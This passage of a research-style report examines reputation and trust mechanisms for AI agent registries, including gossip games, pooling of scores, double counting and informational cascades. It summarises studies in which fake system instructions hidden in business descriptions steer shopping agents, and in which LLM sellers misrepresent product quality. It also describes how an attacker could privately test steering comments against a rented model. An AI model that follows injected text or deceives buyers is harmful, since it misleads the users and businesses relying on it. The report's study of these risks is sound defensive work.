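| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept reputations of their own. About 90% of the gossip was positive, and eBay's early ratings were also mostly positive.

Gossip matters more when agents never meet the same partner twice. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in such a game. One agent could give up a small payoff to give a stranger a larger one, and the stranger then posted a public message about what the agent had done. Without the messages, six of the eight models never helped anyone. With them, the rate of helping ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. These agents had only the gossip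 and their own experience, whereas Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave agents central access to one another's past conduct.

The wording of the messages helped the agents cooperate. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant good conduct. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages. The registries of AI agents have a similar problem when a rating's tag doesn't make its scale clear.

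Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly refused to help. An agent that had never dealt with the others couldn't make that comparison.

The reasoning models mostly refused to help when they knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, even with gossip. Some chat models kept helping although they no longer gained from it. A reasoning model's good record may therefore show mainly that good conduct has benefited it so far, which is how economists would interpret an opportunist's good record.

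*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of opportunism in a simulated market. GPT-4o sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while GPT-4o buyers saw only the advertised quality and each seller's public count of thumbs up and thumbs down. The sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that went to any buyer who proved the claim false.

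Ratings are easier to get right when agents can check the work. *DRF* (2025) had agents rate one another on 30 programming tasks and used the ratings to identify the good agents. It got better results at a lower average cost than the frameworks it was compared with, though the test was small.

A good history can also mislead a model that reads it correctly, and slow-burn manipulation exploits this weakness. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), leading models identified reliable peers from past interactions with more than 85% precision. But the performance of one of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, dropped by more than 40% when the histories pointed to the wrong peers.

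### Text written to steer the reader

Unlike a Beta scorer, which can't process comments, a language model might follow an instruction hidden in one. Hiding instructions this way is called prompt injection. The agent registries give plenty of space for it to raters, who can write their own tags and link to files of any length.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily manipulative text in business descriptions misleads agents that shop for customers. In its simulated markets for restaurants and contractors, some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals to their own descriptions. Others added text that looked like a system instruction to choose them.

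Manipulation by a restaurant had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It usually had little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the stronger of two fake system instructions won the restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini. Fake instructions often won it every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake awards and invented reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

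The businesses made these claims about themselves, and the market kept no record of past dealings. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the models that resisted would also doubt the same claims if they seemed to come from fifty separate customers.

Models also differ in how much they distrust an instruction because of where it appears. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) put the same instructions either in a chat message or in the description of a software tool. Five general-purpose models followed the instructions 36 percentage points less often when they were in the tool description. The difference was only 12 points for five models designed for agent work, which are the models most likely to read records on somebody's behalf.

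Cairn's rating scale gives a 0 to any content that tries to instruct its reader, and on Moltbook Gemma flagged 18 such attempts. The true number may be higher, because Gemma wouldn't have flagged an attempt that succeeded. The rule makes sense when the agent being rated wrote the text. In a registry where strangers write the comments, an attacker could easily lower a rival's rating by posting an injection in the rival's reviews. A reader should instead discount the account that wrote the comment.

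### How steady is one model's verdict?

A language model can contradict itself on identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, with its randomness setting at zero. The model gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 of the prompts. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run, so the instability mattered only in close cases. It would also matter for an agent whose score is near a reader's threshold.

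The order in which offers arrive can matter much more. When Bansal and colleagues varied which business made its offer first, every model chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing the offers, but in the contractor market it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. Some models never waited for a second offer. By contrast, the order of businesses in search results made little difference to the leading models.

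Verdicts usually change more when a different model judges than when the same model judges again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, and different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for public administration, found that scores varied two to four times as much between three judging models as between ten runs of one. Part of this variation arose because some models were consistently stricter than others. On one measure, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.90 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.82, so a typical answer would pass a threshold of 0.85 only if Mistral Large 3 judged it.

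Four judging models in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal work, ranked the competing models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This is probably partly because differences in the judges' strictness don't affect rankings, and averaging over many cases removes much of the noise. But readers of a registry rarely have many ratings of an agent to average.

### One record, several models

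No published study seems to have given several current models the same record of past dealings and compared which targets they trusted. The Amazon experiment comes close, but the models in it chose among sellers' offers rather than judging a history of individual ratings.

A proper test would use a fixed record, including comments, about targets whose later behavior the researchers already know. Several models would get the same instructions and decide whether to deal with each target. Each would do this at least ten times, with the entries in a new random order every time. Otherwise, a preference for whatever comes first could be mistaken for a firm opinion about a target.

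The researchers would then have to separate real disagreement between models from the variation within each one. Suppose model 1 accepts a target in a share p₁ of its runs and model 2 does so in a share p₂. Two runs of model 1 differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and likewise for model 2. A run of model 1 differs from a run of model 2 with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the two within-model figures from this leaves

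(p₁ − p₂)²

If model 1 accepts the target 90% of the time and model 2 accepts it 60% of the time, they differ in 42% of comparisons. Two runs of the same model differ 18% of the time for model 1 and 48% for model 2, or 33% on average, so only 9 of the 42 percentage points come from the choice of model. If both models accept the target 60% of the time, they still differ in 48% of comparisons, which a study that ran each model once would report as serious disagreement.

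Repeating the test without the comments would show whether the models' disagreement comes from the numbers or the text. Another version could add text meant to steer the models' judgments to a few entries. A Beta scorer would be a useful benchmark because its scores don't vary between runs. If it predicted the targets' later behaviour as well as the models did, there would be little reason to accept the models' instability.

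### Would models from a few developers make the same mistakes?

Many agents run on models from a few developers, and Kim and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

The forecasting result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters guess at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses have a variance of 0.0625, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8, even without shared bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026)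 argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on the choice of models and questions.

Knowing who developed a model doesn't reveal much about which mistakes it will share with other models. In the simulated markets, GPT-4o fell for fake instructions that GPT-4.1, from the same developer, mostly resisted. In the games with a scripted partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, like GPT-5.1, concentrated its suspicion on the culprit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. But every model that Bansal and colleagues tested preferred the first offer. Readers using different models would therefore have had some protection against the fake instructions but very little against a business that simply answered fastest.

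Steering text is probably the greater danger when many readers use the same model. An attacker can rent that model, test comments on it privately and post only one that works. Other readers with similar instructions are then likely to be steered by it too. Attackers can also test entries against a published formula, but its designer can calculate in advance how far any single entry could move a score.

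## Should agents combine their verdicts or keep them separate?

Readers whose models or formulas disagree could pool their verdicts into one, but whether they should depends first on whether anybody needs a single answer. A marketplace deciding whether to list a translator needs one, but two readers deciding separately whether to hire it do not. Similarly, Dietrich and List (2014) write in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that people can adopt a collective opinion only when they act for the group and otherwise keep their own.

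### The case for each

A common score saves work because one party can search the record for fake raters on everyone's behalf. It also makes targets easy to compare. Mistakes are easier to fix because a wrongly flagged agent has to appeal only once, whereas with forty private scorers it may never learn which of them marked it down or why.

The best argument against a common score is that readers can get much of its benefit without one. They can share a list of suspected fake raters and still weigh the remaining ratings differently. Being able to make a single appeal also helps only if whoever runs the scorer listens.

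Yu and Singh (2002), in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, favour separate scores. They argue that a large open network may have no authority that everyone accepts, and that whether an agent deserves trust depends on who is asking. When agents score separately, an attacker also has no single formula to beat, and scores specific to each agent can limit what fake identities gain.

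Readers who differ only in how much they stand to lose can apply different thresholds to a common score, but this doesn't work if one reader wants speed and another wants accuracy. A stronger argument for the common score is that separate scorers protect readers less than they seem to, because a false entry in the record reaches every scorer.

*The effect of reputation on trust decisions in inter-enterprise collaborations* (Ruohomaa, 2012) presents a design in which collaborating companies share their experience of one another, but each makes its own decision under a private policy. This seems the better default for agents too, because sharing evidence gives them most of the benefit of cooperation without requiring any of them to accept another's tolerance for risk.

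### Averages, medians and learned weights

Some readers will still want to combine several scorers' estimates. Suppose four scorers put the chance that a target will deliver at 0.8, and a fifth, which an attacker controls, puts it at 0. The average is 0.64 and the median is 0.8. The attacker would have to control three of the five scorers to set the median to any value it chose.

Averaging also gives scorers that aren't malicious a reason to exaggerate. If the fifth scorer believes the score should be 0.6, reporting 0.6 brings the average down only to 0.76, while reporting 0 brings it to 0.64. The median is 0.8 either way, so the scorer gains nothing by exaggerating.

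Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, compared the mean and the median on reviews of up to 100 hotels in each of four cities. They added five-star ratings to a hotel until its rank changed. In Las Vegas this took about 5 ratings under the mean and 41 under the median. Switching between the two moved the average hotel by about ten places, so whoever picks the formula for a common score strongly influences who ranks first.

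The median's advantage here may be partly an artefact of tie-breaking. A hundred hotels rated from one to five stars can have at most five different medians, so many tied. Garcin and colleagues broke the ties by number of reviews, which made the median ranking largely a ranking by popularity.

A reader can also learn which sources to believe. In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003), Yu and Singh adapted a method called weighted majority to agents that ask witnesses about a target. Every witness starts with a weight of 1. Once the reader has dealt with the target itself, it multiplies each witness's weight by

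1 − |report − outcome| / 2

A witness that reported 0.1 for a target that turned out to deserve 0.9 keeps 60% of its weight, while one that was off by only 0.1 keeps 95%.

In a simulation of 100 agents, 10 always reported the opposite of the truth and 20 exaggerated slightly. The average error of the readers' predictions fell from about 0.31 to below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds, and the weights of the agents that always lied fell to about 0.2 after 5,000. Adding witnesses helped much less. At 5,000 rounds, the error was 20% with one witness and 17% with six.

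The simulation assumed that witnesses behave consistently. A witness that is accurate until the one report that matters still has nearly all its weight when it makes that report. Weights also never rise under this rule, so a witness that was careless at first can't regain its influence. The reader learns only from targets it deals with, so the method is slow for a reader that rarely hires.

### Five scorers are not five witnesses

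The main trap in combining verdicts is counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a reader starts from even odds, and five scorers each put the probability that a target is honest at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If each scorer had gathered its own separate evidence, the reader should multiply the odds:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

Suppose five scorers each put the probability that a target is honest at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 1,024 to 1, a probability of 0.999. But if all five have read the same record and drawn the same conclusion from it, the probability is still 0.8. A reader that gains 1 from an honest target and loses 9 to a dishonest one needs a probability of at least 0.9, so it should refuse the deal. If it multiplies the odds, it will accept and lose an average of 1 per deal.

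Dietrich and List derive a matching rule from general principles. Multiplying suits opinions based on private information, but they recommend a geometric average for opinions based on shared information. For a yes-or-no question, this is the geometric mean of the odds, so five scores of 0.8 stay at 0.8. Scores of 0.6 and 0.96 correspond to odds of 1.5 and 24, whose geometric mean is 6, so the combined probability is 0.86, compared with 0.78 for a plain average. They think plain averaging is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closest to the truth.

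Double counting can also occur when two strangers' reports reach a reader through the same friend, because the reader's trust in that friend affects both. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) shows that adding the reports as if they were independent counts that trust twice.

Scorers that share a record may still add something if one notices what another misses. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formula for reports whose errors follow a normal distribution, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. In that case *m* reports are worth

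m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five scorers are worth about 1.2, and no number of scorers is worth more than 1.25. On these assumptions, five scores of 0.8 justify a probability of about 0.84.

Bara tested the problem by having a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. A method that treated every report as independent gave a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. The method worked well again with 16 reports from 16 different memos. Allowing for the shared memo fixed most of the overconfidence, and allowing for the model's tendency to repeat its own errors fixed the rest. The test covered one model and one kind of task.

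Readers can't reliably detect shared evidence from the reports themselves. When two witnesses who are each right 70% of the time agree, the probability that they are right is 0.845 if they are independent but only 0.7 if one copied the other, and the reports look identical in both cases. Bara also tried grouping reports by the similarity of their wording. Rewording the reports changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04.

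Telling a language model to count each source once, to prevent double counting, can make its answers worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six reports, three from each of two sources. Three agreeing reports from one source should get the weight of one report if they are exact copies, three if their errors are independent, and 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. In the independent case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 trials, and their answers got worse. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165, and its answers improved slightly. A reader therefore needs to know how strongly the reports depend on one another as well as where they came from.

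Unanimity also deserves some suspicion, because agents can make correlated errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. When the hidden variables that determined their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the advisers were all wrong on about 1.5% of questions.

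### When verdicts go back into the record

Double counting gets worse if readers add their verdicts to the record and later readers treat those verdicts as new evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how a few early decisions can then determine all the later ones.

In a version of their model adapted to agents, a target is equally likely to be good or bad, and readers decide one after another whether to accept it. Each reader runs a private test that is right 70% of the time and sees earlier readers' verdicts but not their test results.

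The first reader follows its own test. If the second reader's test disagrees with the first reader's verdict, the evidence is balanced and the second reader tosses a coin. If the first two readers both accept, the third accepts even when its own test fails, because the two acceptances outweigh one failed test. Later readers therefore learn nothing about the third reader's test from its verdict, so they are all in the same position as the third, a pattern called an *informational cascade*.

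If each test is right with probability *p*, the chance that the readers eventually settle on the right verdict about a good target is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is 0.75 when *p* is 0.7. A long line of readers thus does barely better than one reader working alone. After twenty acceptances in a row, the probability that the target is good is still 0.75, exactly as it was after two. A Beta scorer that counted them as twenty successes would give 0.95.

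If readers could see one another's test results instead, they would eventually settle on the right answer. Even a little evidence can break a cascade. In this example, if one reader publishes a failed test after the first two acceptances, the next reader has reason to follow its own test again. Agent registries could therefore reduce the risk of cascades by tagging verdicts separately, so that scorers can leave them out. Yu and Singh go further by letting witnesses report only what they observed themselves.

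Real dealings also correct some cascades. If everyone accepts a bad target, it will disappoint its customers, who can then report it. But if everyone refuses a good target, nobody finds out that it is good. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Zhang that patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

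### Camps that form through mistrust

Sharing the underlying evidence helps only if the agents receiving it believe it. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated groups of 2 to 20 honest agents. The groups often split into lasting camps even though the agents shared all their results.

The agents choose between two options, which could represent a familiar supplier and a new one. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is in fact better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent has a *credence*, the probability it gives to B being better. Agents with a credence above 0.5 try B and share the results with everyone. The others choose A and learn nothing new from it.

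Agents doubt results from those who disagree with them. Let *d* be the gap between two agents' credences, and let P(E) be the probability that the listener gave to a result E before hearing about it. After hearing about it, the listener believes that E really happened with probability

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

where *m* is the strength of the mistrust. It then averages the credence it would have if E had happened and the credence it would have if E had not, weighted by these probabilities. If *d* is zero, it accepts the result completely. Once *d* × *m* reaches 1, the probability of E is back at P(E), and the result doesn't change its credence at all.

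Lasting camps can form only if *m* is above 1, because otherwise no two agents can differ enough in how sure they are of B for one to ignore the other completely. With *m* at 2, an agent that is 99% sure of B has no influence on anyone who is 49% sure or less. The doubters don't try B themselves, so once everyone else is sure of it, nothing can change their minds. With *m* at 1, the whole group eventually agrees, but takes two or three times as long as it would without mistrust.

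Good evidence can widen the gap between agents. In one example, a successful trial of B raises one agent's credence from 0.60 to 0.88 and a more sceptical agent's from 0.30 to 0.45. Both move towards the truth but end up further apart, so the sceptic will discount the next result more heavily.

Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the runs ended with agents split into camps, 40% with agreement on B and 10% with agreement on A. These shares depend on the settings, but stronger mistrust consistently left more agents with the worse option. The results were usually even worse when agents treated evidence from distant agents as support for the opposite conclusion.

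Every agent in this model is honest, so mistrust can only do harm, but in an open registry it also keeps out liars. O'Connor and Weatherall mention a related model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent is biased, and the others do better if they can discount its evidence. The danger is in distrusting a source because of its conclusions. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest instead distrusting sources whose evidence keeps differing from that of most others. Yu and Singh also avoid the problem, because they weight each witness by comparing its reports with what the reader later experienced. Occasionally trying a target the reader doubts would help too, since agents in the model always believe their own results.

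### Keeping disagreement understandable

Readers can keep separate verdicts and still find out why they differ. If a scorer publishes only 0.82, another reader can do little with it. The scorer can make the difference easier to trace by adding that 0.82 is the probability of completing a translation worth less than $10, that version 1.3 of its formula calculated it from 14 raters, and that it used entries up to a stated block. A block is one of the numbered batches in which a blockchain stores data.

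The stated type prevents confusion between incompatible scales. The version and block number let the readers *replay* the score, which means running the same formula on the same entries to see if they get the same result. If they do, they can change one part of the formula at a time to find out why they disagree. Otherwise, somebody has made a mistake or used different entries.

Replay also requires the scorer's seed set and settings, copies of any linked files and, if the scorer uses a language model, the model's saved answers. Publishing these helps attackers plan, but without them a wrongly refused agent has little to base an appeal on.

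Typed values and published scorer versions seem untested as ways to resolve disagreements between agents. Replay has at least worked in internet routing, where Jacobsen and colleagues used it to expose inconsistencies between validation programs. Stated confidence has been tested more, including in the Cairn simulations, but Bara's 95% ranges show how misleading it can be when a scorer overlooks shared evidence.

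Readers also need a rule for when scorers conflict. One option is to compare the whole range of scores with the probability at which a deal breaks even. For example, if three scorers put the chance that a target will deliver at 0.75, 0.85 and 0.92, the reader would compare the range from 0.75 to 0.92 with the break-even probability.

| Possible gain and loss | Break-even probability | Scorers above it | Action |
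|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, lose 1 | 0.50 | all three | deal |
| Gain 1, lose 9 | 0.90 | one | settle the conflict first |
| Gain 1, lose 19 | 0.95 | none | refuse |

How to settle the conflict depends on how much the job is worth. If it is worth a few cents, checking would cost more than it could save, so the reader may as well follow the median verdict. If it is worth thousands of dollars, the reader can start with a smaller job, look for evidence outside the record or ask a person.

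Nobody seems to have tested this exact rule. Ruohomaa built and evaluated a system with a similar division of labour, in which software makes routine decisions and people handle cases where there is little evidence or the stakes are high. Using the whole range lets an attacker who controls a single scorer force a labour-intensive review of any target. A reader with five scorers could guard against that by ignoring the highest and lowest scores.
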